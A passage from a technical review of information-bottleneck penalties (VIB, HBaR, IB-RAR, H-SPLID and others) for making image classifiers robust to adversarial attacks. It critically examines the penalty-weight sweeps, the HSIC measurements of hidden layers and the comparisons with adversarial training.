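### Sweeps of noisy bottlenecks

Alemi and colleagues varied β, the weight of VIB's compression penalty, over many powers of ten on MNIST. Clean error was lowest, at 1.13%, when β was 0.001, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. It rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, because the hidden representation Z then held fewer than the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

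To measure robustness, they trained three networks at each β and attacked the first 1,000 test images. Accuracy under FGSM, relative to that of an ordinary network, increased with β. The ordinary network scored about 5% at radius 0.35 and 1% at radius 0.5, so even a large relative gain can leave absolute accuracy low.

VIB networks were also tested with an attack from Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful change in Euclidean distance. Ordinary networks had 0% accuracy under this attack, while VIB networks did better over a broad range of β. But the attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so an adversarial example exists for any network that can give more than one answer. An accuracy above zero therefore partly measures how often the search ran out of steps before finding one. VIB networks also resisted the attack when β was practically zero, so the penalty cannot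 account for all of the gain.

The β at which VIB is most robust is uncertain. Korshunova and colleagues put it at 0.1 in the original FGSM results and at 0.01 in their own re-run. A peak at 0.1 is hard to reconcile with Alemi and colleagues' report that every network they attacked had a clean accuracy above 98.4%, because clean error rises sharply when β exceeds 0.01.

On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues found the best clean accuracy, 80.12%, at β = 0.01, where Z held about 45 bits of information on each image. At β = 0, Z held more than 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. The attack experiments on ImageNet used only β = 0.01, so they do not show how robustness changes with β.

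*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) varied CEB's compression setting, ρ. According to Korshunova and colleagues, some of the resulting networks were more accurate than adversarially trained ones under PGD attacks, without losing clean accuracy. The penalty weight is e^(−ρ), so raising ρ by 1 divides the weight by about 2.7. HBaR's three successful values of λx span a factor of only 1.4. A sweep that changes ρ in steps of 1 could miss an equally narrow peak in robustness.

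### Sweeps of IB-RAR and H-SPLID

Xu and colleagues varied both IB-RAR weights together under adversarial training, keeping the input weight at a tenth of the label weight. They attacked a VGG16 with PGD, CW and FGSM, and a ResNet-18 with PGD, FAB and FGSM. For VGG16, the best weight depended on the attack in parts of the range. When the label weight went from 4.0 to 2.0, or from 0.02 to 0, accuracy under PGD changed differently from accuracy under CW and FGSM.

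Their HSIC terms use clean images, so the input term never receives the PGD images used in training. This counts against their explanation that the input term removes information about those images. A simpler possibility is that adversarial training with PGD prepares the network best for PGD, regardless of the penalty.

The penalty weights selected for VGG16 are 2,000 times larger than those for ResNet-18. The networks differ in training method as well as architecture, but the gap is a strong reason not to reuse one network's penalty weights for another.

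H-SPLID has the most detailed sweep, in which Miklautz and colleagues varied one weight at a time on the four-animal COCO dataset. The peak is clearest for λn, the weight of the penalty that pulls the non-salient coordinates towards a common mean.

| λn | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 3/255 | Salient coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.80 | 55.02 | 35.83 | 199 |
| 0.05 | 98.23 | 60.03 | 40.61 | 108 |
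| 0.1 | 98.09 | 61.06 | 40.52 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 97.45 | 68.01 | 57.07 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 61.30 | 43.95 | 35.07 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 32.74 | 32.74 | 32.74 | 0 |

In this sweep, robust accuracy falls after the peak because the network loses its salient coordinates. At λn = 1.0 none remain, so the output layer receives the same input for every image and the network assigns every image the same class. Clean accuracy falls along with robust accuracy, unlike in HBaR's sweep.

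In H-SPLID, the weight closest to HBaR's λx is ρs, which multiplies the HSIC between the image and the salient coordinates. As ρs rose from 0.01 to 1.0, PGD accuracy at radius 2/255 stayed between 55.01% and 61.35% and was highest at 1.0. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%. A penalty on HSIC with the image can therefore be easier to tune than HBaR's was on CIFAR-10. H-SPLID applies the penalty to a single layer, gives cross-entropy a weight of 10 and starts from a network that can already classify the images. Any of these differences could make it more stable.

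The weight ρn sets the strength of the penalty on label information outside the salient coordinates. PGD accuracy at radius 2/255 stays between 57% and 60% as ρn rises from 0.01 to 0.2, but at 0.5 the network collapses to a constant classifier.

Some details make these results harder to interpret. Miklautz and colleagues say the sweeps start from their best configuration, but the row that all four weight sweeps share has λn = 0.05 and a PGD accuracy of 60.03%, well below the 68.01% at λn = 0.2. The accuracies also match their results for attacks on the background alone rather than the whole image. The small ± values probably come from repeating the attack on one trained network, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

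The published mask formula cannot explain the table either, because it removes coordinates from the salient part only when λs is greater than λn. The best configuration has λs = 0.1 and λn = 0.2, but only 14 of 512 coordinates are salient. The code probably does something that the formula leaves out.

Settings outside the penalty can matter as much as its weights. With the best weights, a learning rate of 0.0005 gave 69.44% accuracy under PGD at radius 2/255. A rate ten times lower gave 46.78%, and one ten times higher made the network collapse. The best weight in any sweep may therefore be best only for the learning rate used.

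### What could cause a peak

HBaR's low accuracy at λx values below the CIFAR-10 peak may come from too little compression. When λx is small, the label term dominates, and that term alone lowered PGD accuracy to 1.90%. A larger λx would have to cancel this harm before it could bring any benefit. The last hidden layer's HSIC with the image also drops steeply between λx = 0.004 and 0.005, where PGD accuracy jumps.

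Loss of label information plausibly explains only the end of the curve's right-hand side. From λx = 0.006 to 0.007, PGD accuracy falls by more than half while clean accuracy falls by 0.22 points. By Fano's inequality, Z_M must hold at least 2.90 bits of label information at the first setting and 2.89 at the second. Z_M could have lost label information and still be above these minimums, but clean accuracy gives no sign of such a loss. The explanation is more plausible at λx = 0.01, where clean accuracy drops to 92.33%. Before that point, the classes may have moved closer together without mixing, as they may have done on MNIST.

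Unstable training could explain both the rise and the fall in robustness as the penalty weight increases. The penalty creates competing demands, and small differences in the network's initial weights might determine which one training favors. Korshunova and colleagues trained ten CEB networks per setting and found large differences in robustness between them. Some runs collapsed completely, mainly under the strongest compression. With only one run per penalty weight, such differences would look like an effect of the penalty weight.

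PGD might fail at some weights because of gradient obfuscation. If so, 34.85% would mark the weight at which the attack works worst. This has happened with related penalties. The PGD accuracy of CEB networks fell when Korshunova and colleagues restarted the attack from more random points.

One experiment could test all four explanations. It would train ten networks from different random starts at each of several values of λx between 0.004 and 0.01, and run both PGD and AutoAttack on all of them. It would also train a new classifier on each network's frozen Z_M to check how much usable label information remains.

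| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too little compression | AutoAttack accuracy rises up to the peak in nearly every set of runs, and the peak moves to a lower λx when λy is lower |
| Loss of label information | The new classifier's clean accuracy falls on the right of the peak |
| Unstable training | The peak moves or disappears between sets of runs, and differences within a setting are as large as those between settings |
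| Failed attack | The peak is much lower or absent under AutoAttack |

More than one of these causes may contribute, so the experiment should compare the whole curves and not just the best points. Another check takes less computation because it needs only the trained networks from the original sweep. An experimenter could create attacked images with the networks at λx = 0.005 and 0.007 and test them on the network at 0.006. If these images fool that network more often than images made by running PGD on it directly, PGD is failing at the peak.

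### Choosing a weight without tuning on the test attack

Picking the weight with the highest accuracy under the test attack inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. It also favours weights at which that attack fails. Xu and colleagues selected their weights by accuracy under PGD, one of the attacks in their final results, and also considered clean accuracy.

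Miklautz and colleagues used a better procedure. They set aside 20% of the training images, chose the penalty weights that gave the highest PGD accuracy on them, and then tested on separate images with both PGD and AutoAttack. PGD is only one kind of gradient attack, so tuning against it could still favour penalty weights that make gradients misleading. On COCO they also trained each method three times and kept the run with the highest robust validation accuracy, which benefits methods whose results vary a lot between runs.

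They tuned HBaR in the same way, but tried only four values of λx: 0, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. On the CIFAR-10 curve, the three non-zero values correspond to PGD accuracies of 2.91%, 23.73% and 2.90%, the highest of which is 11 points below the accuracy at the best setting. If the peak on COCO is equally narrow, their comparison may underestimate HBaR.

Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy under attack when choosing the penalty weight. On the CIFAR-10 curve, the largest λx that lowers clean accuracy by at most half a point is 0.008, where PGD accuracy is 8.43%, slightly worse than with no penalty. Alemi and colleagues suggest choosing β for VIB using only the training images. Averaging predictions over several noisy draws of Z helps at some values of β, and they found the best clean accuracy roughly where this benefit disappears. They did not study the method in depth, and it is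 meant to improve clean accuracy rather than robustness.

A safer procedure would choose the penalty weight using validation images and strong attacks with several restarts, including at least one attack that does not rely on gradients. The designer would train several networks at each promising weight and compare their average accuracy, instead of keeping the best run. If two weights have similar averages, the designer would prefer the one whose neighbouring weights also do well, because a small change in the training set-up is less likely to reduce its accuracy sharply. The final test would use new images and an attack that was not used to choose the weight.

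## Measurements of hidden layers and what they predict

In HBaR's CIFAR-10 results, neither the HSIC between Z_M and the image nor the HSIC between Z_M and the label predicts robustness on its own. A combination of the two separates most of the weak networks from the better ones, but it is too coarse to find the narrow peak in robustness. A designer who wants the most robust network therefore cannot choose λx by measuring these dependences alone, and still has to test networks against attacks.

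### HSIC over the course of training

Wang and colleagues recorded both HSIC values of Z_M, clean accuracy and PGD accuracy after every epoch. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared three networks trained on clean images: one with cross-entropy only, one with high HBaR weights and one with low HBaR weights. They set the low weights so that the cross-entropy and HSIC terms were similar in size after the first epoch. All three networks reached good clean accuracy, but only the high-weight network gained much accuracy under PGD. On MNIST, its PGD accuracy was still below that of a constant classifier.

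In both HBaR networks, the HSIC with the label rose quickly at first, and the HSIC with the image rose too. Then the HSIC with the image fell while the HSIC with the label stayed high. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) described the same sequence for mutual information.

HBaR's loss could produce this sequence by itself. At the best CIFAR-10 weights, one more unit of HSIC with the label lowers the loss by 0.05, and one more unit of HSIC with the image raises it by 0.006. Early in training, increasing dependence on the label therefore lowers the penalty even if dependence on the image grows eight times as fast. Once the HSIC with the label nears its limit of 9, the penalty can fall further mainly through less dependence on the image. The low-weight networks went through both phases and remained easy to fool, so the phases are not a sign of robustness.

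The final HSIC with the image doesn't order the three networks consistently either. On MNIST it was highest for the cross-entropy network and lowest for the low-weight network, and on CIFAR-10 the order was reversed. The high-weight network was in the middle both times. Wang and colleagues attribute the high-weight network's robustness to the label term, because that network's HSIC with the label was much higher than the low-weight network's.

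### Testing the prediction on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 sweep of λx provides a larger test, with eleven networks.

| λx | HSIC(X, Z_M) | HSIC(Y, Z_M) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.45 | 4.76 | 8.57 |
| 0.001 | 43.48 | 8.93 | 2.91 |
| 0.002 | 43.15 | 8.92 | 2.29 |
| 0.003 | 41.95 | 8.90 | 3.98 |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 8.77 | 5.23 |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 8.45 | 23.73 |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 8.30 | 34.85 |
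| 0.007 | 4.81 | 8.24 | 15.80 |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 8.21 | 8.43 |
| 0.009 | 3.96 | 8.14 | 10.83 |
| 0.01 | 4.09 | 7.87 | 2.90 |

Low dependence on the image is not enough for robustness. The network without a penalty has the lowest HSIC with the image, but its PGD accuracy is only a quarter of the best network's. The seven networks with HSIC below 12 range in PGD accuracy from 2.90% to 34.85%. High dependence goes with low robustness in these networks, since the four with HSIC above 30 all score below 6%.

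The rank correlation with PGD accuracy is −0.39 for HSIC with the image and −0.34 for HSIC with the label (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with eleven networks would require a correlation beyond about −0.62. If anything, networks with more label dependence are less robust. The two HSIC values also rank the networks in almost the same order, so their effects are hard to separate.

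Networks with nearly equal HSIC values can differ greatly in PGD accuracy. When λx rises from 0.006 to 0.007, the HSIC with the image falls by 1.26 and the HSIC with the label by 0.06, but PGD accuracy falls by 19 points. The ratio of the two HSIC values doesn't help predict accuracy either, since it is almost the same without a penalty (1.38) as at λx = 0.006 (1.37).

On MNIST, networks whose hidden layers depend less on the image are sometimes less robust. Two HBaR networks with HSIC values of 8.86 and 10.44 had a PGD accuracy of 0.00%, while those with values near 16 reached 5% to 8%.

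A fairer test of the information bottleneck would combine both values, as its objective does. *IBNorm* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a normalisation layer that pulls activations towards their mean, on the premise that robustness rises with a combined score of this kind, though its score uses mutual information and sums over all layers. A simple HSIC version, HSIC(Y, Z_M) − 0.035 · HSIC(X, Z_M), has a rank correlation of 0.67 with PGD accuracy over the eleven CIFAR-10 networks. With the same factor of 0.035, the seven MNIST networks that reached 5% to 8% also score higher than all those near 0%.

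This is the best support in these numbers for the bottleneck account, but it is weak. The factor 0.035 comes from a search for values that rank the most robust CIFAR-10 network first, and any value from 0.028 to 0.047 does this. For λx from 0.005 to 0.008, the score stays between 8.05 and 8.09, while PGD accuracy ranges from 8% to 35%. The network without a penalty has by far the lowest score, but it is more robust under PGD than six of the ten penalised networks.

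Changing λx changes the whole network, so a correlation across the sweep would not show that the HSIC values themselves affect robustness. A better experiment would train networks to the same pair of HSIC values by different methods and compare their robustness. Adversarially trained networks would be an obvious choice for this comparison, since they are much more robust, but Wang and colleagues report HSIC values only for networks trained on clean images.

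### Penalising one layer at a time

The HSIC values above describe only the last hidden layer. To choose IB-RAR's layers, Xu and colleagues tested how much a penalty on each part of a network contributes. The results below are for VGG16 networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Penalised layers | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | 89.32 | 0.04 |
| Convolutional block 2 | 90.17 | 0.05 |
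| Convolutional block 3 | 90.53 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional block 4 | 89.66 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional block 5 | 89.58 | 8.25 |
| First fully connected layer | 91.04 | 9.85 |
| Second fully connected layer | 90.97 | 3.27 |
| All layers | 91.96 | 25.61 |
| Block 5 and both fully connected layers | 90.97 | 35.86 |

Penalising any of the first four blocks alone has no benefit. One likely reason is that a penalty on a layer sends gradients only to that layer and the ones before it. The later layers still train on cross-entropy alone and can amplify whatever small differences remain.

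Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. In VGG16, penalising any one of the last four blocks or layers alone helped, giving PGD accuracies from 6.44% to 16.83%. In ResNet-18, penalising the last layer helped most, giving 6.13%. Networks trained with cross-entropy alone scored below 1%.

None of these single-layer results beats a constant classifier, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 19.6% on SVHN, where "1" is the most common digit. In the same work, a VGG16 trained with MART on SVHN kept returning to an accuracy of 19.587%, the share of 1s in the test set, so it was probably predicting the same class for every image. Using the IB-RAR loss for just the first epoch fixed this. The label term may be responsible, because a constant representation does not depend on the label. Xu and colleagues say that a different learning rate or batch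 size can also solve the problem.

The ten-point advantage of penalising the selected layers over penalising all layers is uncertain, because the 35.86% for the selected layers was measured with IB-RAR's channel mask, and Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the network with all layers penalised also had it. The removal experiment gave only 12.39% without the mask, so if the all-layer network lacked it, the mask could account for the whole difference.

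The results are discouraging for penalising only the last hidden layer. In the CIFAR-10 VGG16, penalising that layer alone gave a third of the PGD accuracy obtained by penalising only the layer before it. H-SPLID penalises only the last hidden layer, and its HSIC terms added about ten points under PGD, but at a quarter of the radius and with four classes. The single-layer IB-RAR penalty may also have been too weak, because if Xu and colleagues kept the same weight throughout, one layer contributed much less to the loss than all the layers together.

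### Whether ReLU networks compress at all

HBaR and IB-RAR explicitly reward compression. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training also compresses the image, which matters for any claim that compression explains a network's behaviour. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed their two phases in small, fully connected networks. Westphal and colleagues recount that Saxe and colleagues (2019) found compression in networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, but not in ReLU networks, which still generalised well.

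Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) gave a theoretical reason to doubt that mutual information falls during training. In a network without noise, it is constant or infinite, so it cannot fall. The measured fall can come from the estimator, which sorts each unit's output into bins. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, a tanh unit's output lands in the top bin whenever its input is above about 1.7. As the weights grow, more images share the same bins and the estimate falls, even though the exact outputs still differ. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they do not pile up at the top in the same way.

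ReLU networks may still compress in a useful sense. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites two studies that support this. Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task. Wickstrøm and colleagues (2023) found a fitting phase followed by a compression phase in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. However, Xu and colleagues, using HSIC, found no compression in the fourth convolutional block of a VGG16 trained on the same dataset with cross-entropy.

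The choice of estimator may explain part of this disagreement. Spiridonov and colleagues cite a review by Geiger (2022), which found that the estimator profoundly affects such results. HSIC avoids the problem of infinite values, but its kernel width, like a bin width, determines which differences count. The HBaR results cannot settle the dispute, because its ReLU networks were trained with a loss that directly rewards compression.

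### Two recent measurements

Westphal and colleagues propose a different measure, which they say tracks adversarial vulnerability where the standard one fails. They first define a variable Q that combines the network's prediction with the correct label and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance. For N input features, such as pixels, their complexity term is proportional to

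(1/2N) Σ_i [ I(X^(−i), Q) + I(X^i, Q) ],

where X^i is one feature and X^(−i) is all the others. The term is high when single features, or the image with one feature missing, determine Q. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it does not measure a hidden layer at all.

Westphal and colleagues' evidence on robustness comes from an MNIST experiment with FGSM training, in which the strongest attack kept the network from learning properly. The new term stayed high in that network and fell quickly in those that trained successfully, but clean accuracy could also distinguish them. A test of robustness would attack all the networks at the same radius after training, and they do not describe one.

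The standard term barely changed with the radius, but it may have had little chance of showing a difference. It was measured on a layer of 20 units with 30 bins each, which gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible combinations of bins. If nearly every image has its own combination, the estimate depends on the number of images and hardly on the network.

Westphal and colleagues repeated several experiments with two more estimators, but not the experiment with attacks. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, their measure showed compression at every depth when they estimated it with bins, but no interpretable pattern with either of the other estimators.

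Spiridonov and colleagues measure how much of a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, rather than estimating mutual information. For each convolutional layer, they take small patches of the input, compute the layer's output for each patch, and fit a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. Recoverability is the share of the variance that the decoder reconstructs on new images. In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, the decoder could reconstruct nearly all of the first layer's input but only 10% to 40% of the last layer's (counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel).

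Much of this loss does not come from training. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones changed average recoverability by at most about 0.1, and increased it in 10 of 13 networks. A similar control would help interpret HBaR's measurements, because a low HSIC in Z_M could partly reflect the architecture.

Recoverability and mutual information can also rank layers differently by how much of their input they keep. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random filters in four ResNet-18 layers, using a Gaussian model in which they could compute both measures exactly. In 6 of 16 comparisons, the filters with the higher mutual information had the lower recoverability. Recoverability gives most weight to directions in which the input varies a lot, whereas mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise.

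The difference matters for attacks, although Spiridonov and colleagues did not test robustness. An attacker can change an image in directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. A network could therefore have low recoverability and still pass on the small changes that an attack needs.

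## Comparisons with other training methods

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy, but published comparisons do not support replacing it with a penalty on hidden representations. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on clean images with a penalty are much less accurate than adversarially trained networks under the same attack. Adding the HBaR penalty to adversarial training raises AutoAttack accuracy by an average of only 0.6 points on the CIFAR datasets.

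### Penalties instead of adversarial training

Wang and colleagues report results for both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using 20 steps of PGD at radius 8/255. Accuracies here and below are percentages.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| HBaR, clean images | 95.35 | 34.85 |
| PGD training | 84.71 | 47.54 |
| TRADES | 84.07 | 52.36 |
| MART | 82.15 | 53.67 |

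HBaR's clean accuracy is 11 points higher than TRADES's, but its PGD accuracy, 34.85%, is 17.5 points lower. That figure is the peak of a narrow curve, so even this comparison favours HBaR. Wang and colleagues themselves call HBaR's robustness gain without adversarial training modest.

Without adversarial training, IB-RAR is also less robust than ordinary PGD training. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under ten-step PGD is 35.86%, compared with 42.45% for PGD training. Xu and colleagues conclude that bottleneck methods alone cannot outperform strong adversarial training. On clean images, IB-RAR reaches 91.50% and PGD training 75.02%, so the penalty could still suit someone who cannot accept a large loss of clean accuracy, provided its robustness holds up under stronger attacks.

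Wang and colleagues also compared HBaR with three related methods on the same ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was 95.27% for HBaR, 92.35% for VIB, 92.93% for Greenfeld and Shalit's penalty on prediction errors, and 59.18% for the layer-by-layer HSIC method of Ma and colleagues. HBaR was the most robust in almost every test with PGD, CW and AutoAttack, although the paper shows these accuracies only as curves.

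VIB is the most informative competitor. The layer-by-layer method did not learn the task well, so its low robustness is unsurprising, and Greenfeld and Shalit designed their penalty for changes in the data distribution rather than for attacks. Wang and colleagues followed the recommended settings and tuning strategies for each competitor, but VIB's robustness depends heavily on β, and a wider search over β might have narrowed the gap.

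Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with VGG16, in which IB-RAR was more robust than both HBaR and VIB. In both papers, the new method performed best, and its designers tested all the competing methods themselves.

### A conditional bottleneck for spiking networks

*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also describes training without attacked images. In a spiking network, units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. Each unit adds incoming pulses to an internal voltage that decays over time, and emits a pulse when the voltage crosses a threshold. Their network processes each image over several time steps, usually four, and computes a mean and variance for each coordinate of Z from the accumulated pulses.

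The loss has the same form as CEB's, with a penalty weight of 0.4 in most experiments, but the class references have learned variances as well as learned means. If an image has mean μ and standard deviation s in one coordinate, and its class reference has mean m and standard deviation t, the KL term for that coordinate is

ln(t/s) + [s² + (μ − m)²] / (2t²) − ½.

A class can therefore have a wide reference in coordinates where its images differ a lot and a narrow one elsewhere. Zha and colleagues argue that this separates classes better than VIB's single reference, which pulls every class towards the same point.

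The first tests of the method used random noise. With 30% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images replaced by black or white, accuracy was 85.59% without a bottleneck, 86.61% with a standard bottleneck and 87.13% with the conditional one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 55.90%, 57.08% and 58.40%. The conditional bottleneck was the best of six methods in 15 of 18 noise tests, but its advantage over the standard bottleneck was always less than two percentage points.

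Random noise is a much easier test than an attack. Zha and colleagues also ran FGSM, seven-step PGD and a similar iterative attack at radii of 4/255 and 8/255, and report that the penalty improved accuracy. A spiking unit's threshold has no useful gradient, so these attacks use a smooth approximation of the threshold, and a poor approximation would make the network look more robust than it is. Zha and colleagues describe this robustness as a by-product, not as a replacement for adversarial training.

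### H-SPLID's test on four animals

H-SPLID has the largest reported advantage over other methods that train on clean images. In 2025, Miklautz and colleagues compared it with HBaR and six other methods on the four-animal COCO dataset. The other six include weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and group lasso, which pushes whole groups of weights to zero. The table gives the main results for attacks on the whole image.

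| Method | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.1 | 34.2 | 45.5 | 20.9 |
| HBaR | 97.1 | 41.9 | 50.4 | 25.2 |
| Weight decay | 94.3 | 40.7 | 53.5 | 29.3 |
| Group lasso on weights | 92.6 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 29.5 |
| H-SPLID | 97.9 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 |

At radius 2/255, HBaR raises AutoAttack accuracy by 4.3 points over cross-entropy, while weight decay raises it by 8.4. Weight decay needs no kernels or measure of dependence, so this result seriously challenges HBaR. However, HBaR does slightly better than weight decay under PGD, and it loses 1.0 point of clean accuracy, compared with 3.8 for weight decay.

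Most of the AutoAttack scores at 2/255 are also worse than a constant classifier's. In Miklautz and colleagues' experiments with penalty weights, a network that collapsed to predicting a single class scored 32.74% on this dataset. Of the methods they compared, only H-SPLID beats that score at 2/255, by 16 points.

The results for H-SPLID are promising but do not show that it can replace adversarial training. The comparison includes no adversarially trained network, the task has only four classes, and the attack radius is a quarter of the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Miklautz and colleagues also used the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised defences instead of the standard set of four attacks.

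The HBaR and H-SPLID papers share two authors, Jennifer Dy and Stratis Ioannidis. A basic mistake in running HBaR is therefore less likely, but the comparison is not an independent test of either method.

H-SPLID's design is particularly suited to resisting attacks on irrelevant parts of an image. When AutoAttack could change only the background, at radius 3/255, H-SPLID's accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 38.8% for the best competitor. In another test, networks had to classify the left of two handwritten digits while PGD altered the right one at a radius of 1.0, enough to turn it into any picture. Accuracy fell from 96.86% to 31.76% for a cross-entropy network and from 97.14% to 87.46% for H-SPLID.

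HBaR does relatively well on ordinary image corruptions. Miklautz and colleagues altered photographs of skin lesions by changing the brightness, blurring or covering small patches, always outside the lesion. HBaR came second to H-SPLID in all three tests. With covered patches, cross-entropy scored 62.87%, HBaR 66.18% and H-SPLID 69.50%, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.1 points over ten runs. These results fit the view that HSIC penalties are better suited to changes in the data than to adversarial attacks.

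### Adding HBaR to adversarial training

Wang and colleagues added HBaR to PGD training, TRADES and MART. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies as the mean ± standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset and network | Training | Without HBaR | With HBaR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD | 86.62 ± 0.17 | 91.57 ± 0.12 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, LeNet | TRADES | 89.66 ± 0.09 | 89.99 ± 0.16 | 0.33 |
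| MNIST, LeNet | MART | 88.36 ± 0.18 | 89.99 ± 0.13 | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.42 ± 0.06 | 44.46 ± 0.17 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.38 ± 0.07 | 49.43 ± 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 47.97 ± 0.16 | 48.21 ± 0.10 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 47.25 ± 0.12 | 47.60 ± 0.13 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 52.71 ± 0.17 | 53.53 ± 0.13 | 0.82 |
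| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 45.48 ± 0.10 | 46.99 ± 0.14 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 20.91 ± 0.13 | 21.61 ± 0.06 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 26.91 ± 0.17 | 27.46 ± 0.10 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 25.09 ± 0.18 | 25.21 ± 0.11 | 0.12 |

All twelve gains are positive, which would be very unlikely if HBaR had no effect. Three of the nine CIFAR gains (0.05, 0.12 and 0.24) are smaller than two standard deviations. But each figure is an average of five runs, so its standard error is smaller than the standard deviation. The gain of 0.24 is about three standard errors, while 0.05 and 0.12 are less than two and could be noise.

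The reported standard deviations may be too small. For TRADES on MNIST under 20-step PGD, Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.006 points, which would require the five networks' scores to agree to within about two of the 10,000 test images. Independently trained networks rarely match that closely. The runs may have agreed because they shared their initial weights, since Wang and colleagues mention using the same random initialisation for all methods.

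The gain of 1.04 points for ResNet-18 with PGD training is also doubtful. These networks are less accurate under CW than under AutoAttack, which should normally be the stronger test. Their accuracy under CW is 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it, a gain of 0.63 points.

Other changes make a much larger difference than adding HBaR. Replacing ResNet-18 with WideResNet-28-10 under TRADES raises AutoAttack accuracy by 3.3 points. On ResNet-18, TRADES alone is 4.9 points more robust than PGD training with HBaR, although the two also used different optimisers. On MNIST, PGD training with HBaR is the best of the six combinations.

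When HBaR is added to PGD training, the gain in clean accuracy may matter more than the extra robustness. Clean accuracy rises from 84.71% to 85.73% with ResNet-18, from 86.63% to 87.91% with WideResNet-28-10, and from 59.91% to 63.84% on CIFAR-100. Adding HBaR to TRADES or MART changes clean accuracy by about half a point or less.

### IB-RAR and its weak baseline

Xu and colleagues report larger gains for IB-RAR, averaging 2.66 points over five attacks, but they did not use AutoAttack. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, IB-RAR raises accuracy against PGD attacks by 2.6 points when combined with PGD training and by 0.2 with TRADES, but lowers it by 0.3 with MART. Accuracy against CW attacks rises by 3.5 to 4.0 points. With ResNet-18, accuracy against PGD attacks rises by 0.2 to 0.3 points with PGD training and TRADES, and by 2.8 with MART.

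The biggest improvements are on CIFAR-100, where the baseline networks are unusually weak. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, and also report accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Reported by | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Xu and colleagues | 39.88 | 9.74 |
| PGD training with IB-RAR | Xu and colleagues | 37.68 | 16.60 |
| MART | Xu and colleagues | 39.91 | 12.30 |
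| MART with IB-RAR | Xu and colleagues | 40.65 | 23.44 |
| PGD training | Wang and colleagues | 59.91 | 26.05 |
| MART | Wang and colleagues | 58.42 | 29.17 |

IB-RAR nearly doubles MART's PGD accuracy in these experiments, but the result is still lower than Wang and colleagues' networks reach without a penalty. Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 are also weak, with a clean accuracy of 75.05% after PGD training, compared with 84.71% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. One possible cause is the strong weight decay of 0.01 that Xu and colleagues used throughout. IB-RAR may therefore be compensating for poor training settings, and a well-trained network might gain much less.

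### Comparing an image with its attacked copy

HBaR and IB-RAR compute their penalties on clean images even during adversarial training. Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, instead treat a clean image x and its attacked copy x′ as two views of the same picture. They split the information that the representation z holds about x into three parts:

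I(x,z) = I(x,z | x′) + I(x,x′) − I(x,x′ | z).

The right-hand side is the information in z that only the clean image has, plus the information that the two images share, minus the shared information missing from z. For example, suppose x consists of five independent bits and the attack scrambles two of them. A z that copies x has 2 + 3 − 0 = 5 bits, one that keeps only the shared information has 0 + 3 − 0 = 3 bits, and a constant z has 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 bits. The aim is a z with exactly the three shared bits.

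The loss includes cross-entropy on both the original and attacked images, and a symmetrised KL divergence between their distributions over the hidden representation, which increases when the attack moves the representation. A further term rewards mutual information between the two images' representations, z and z′. A constant representation would make both the divergence and the mutual information zero, so this term opposes collapse without using the label.

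TRADES compares only the predicted class probabilities. Yu and colleagues report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods of this kind on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their ablation experiments indicate that the shared representation is important for the improvement.

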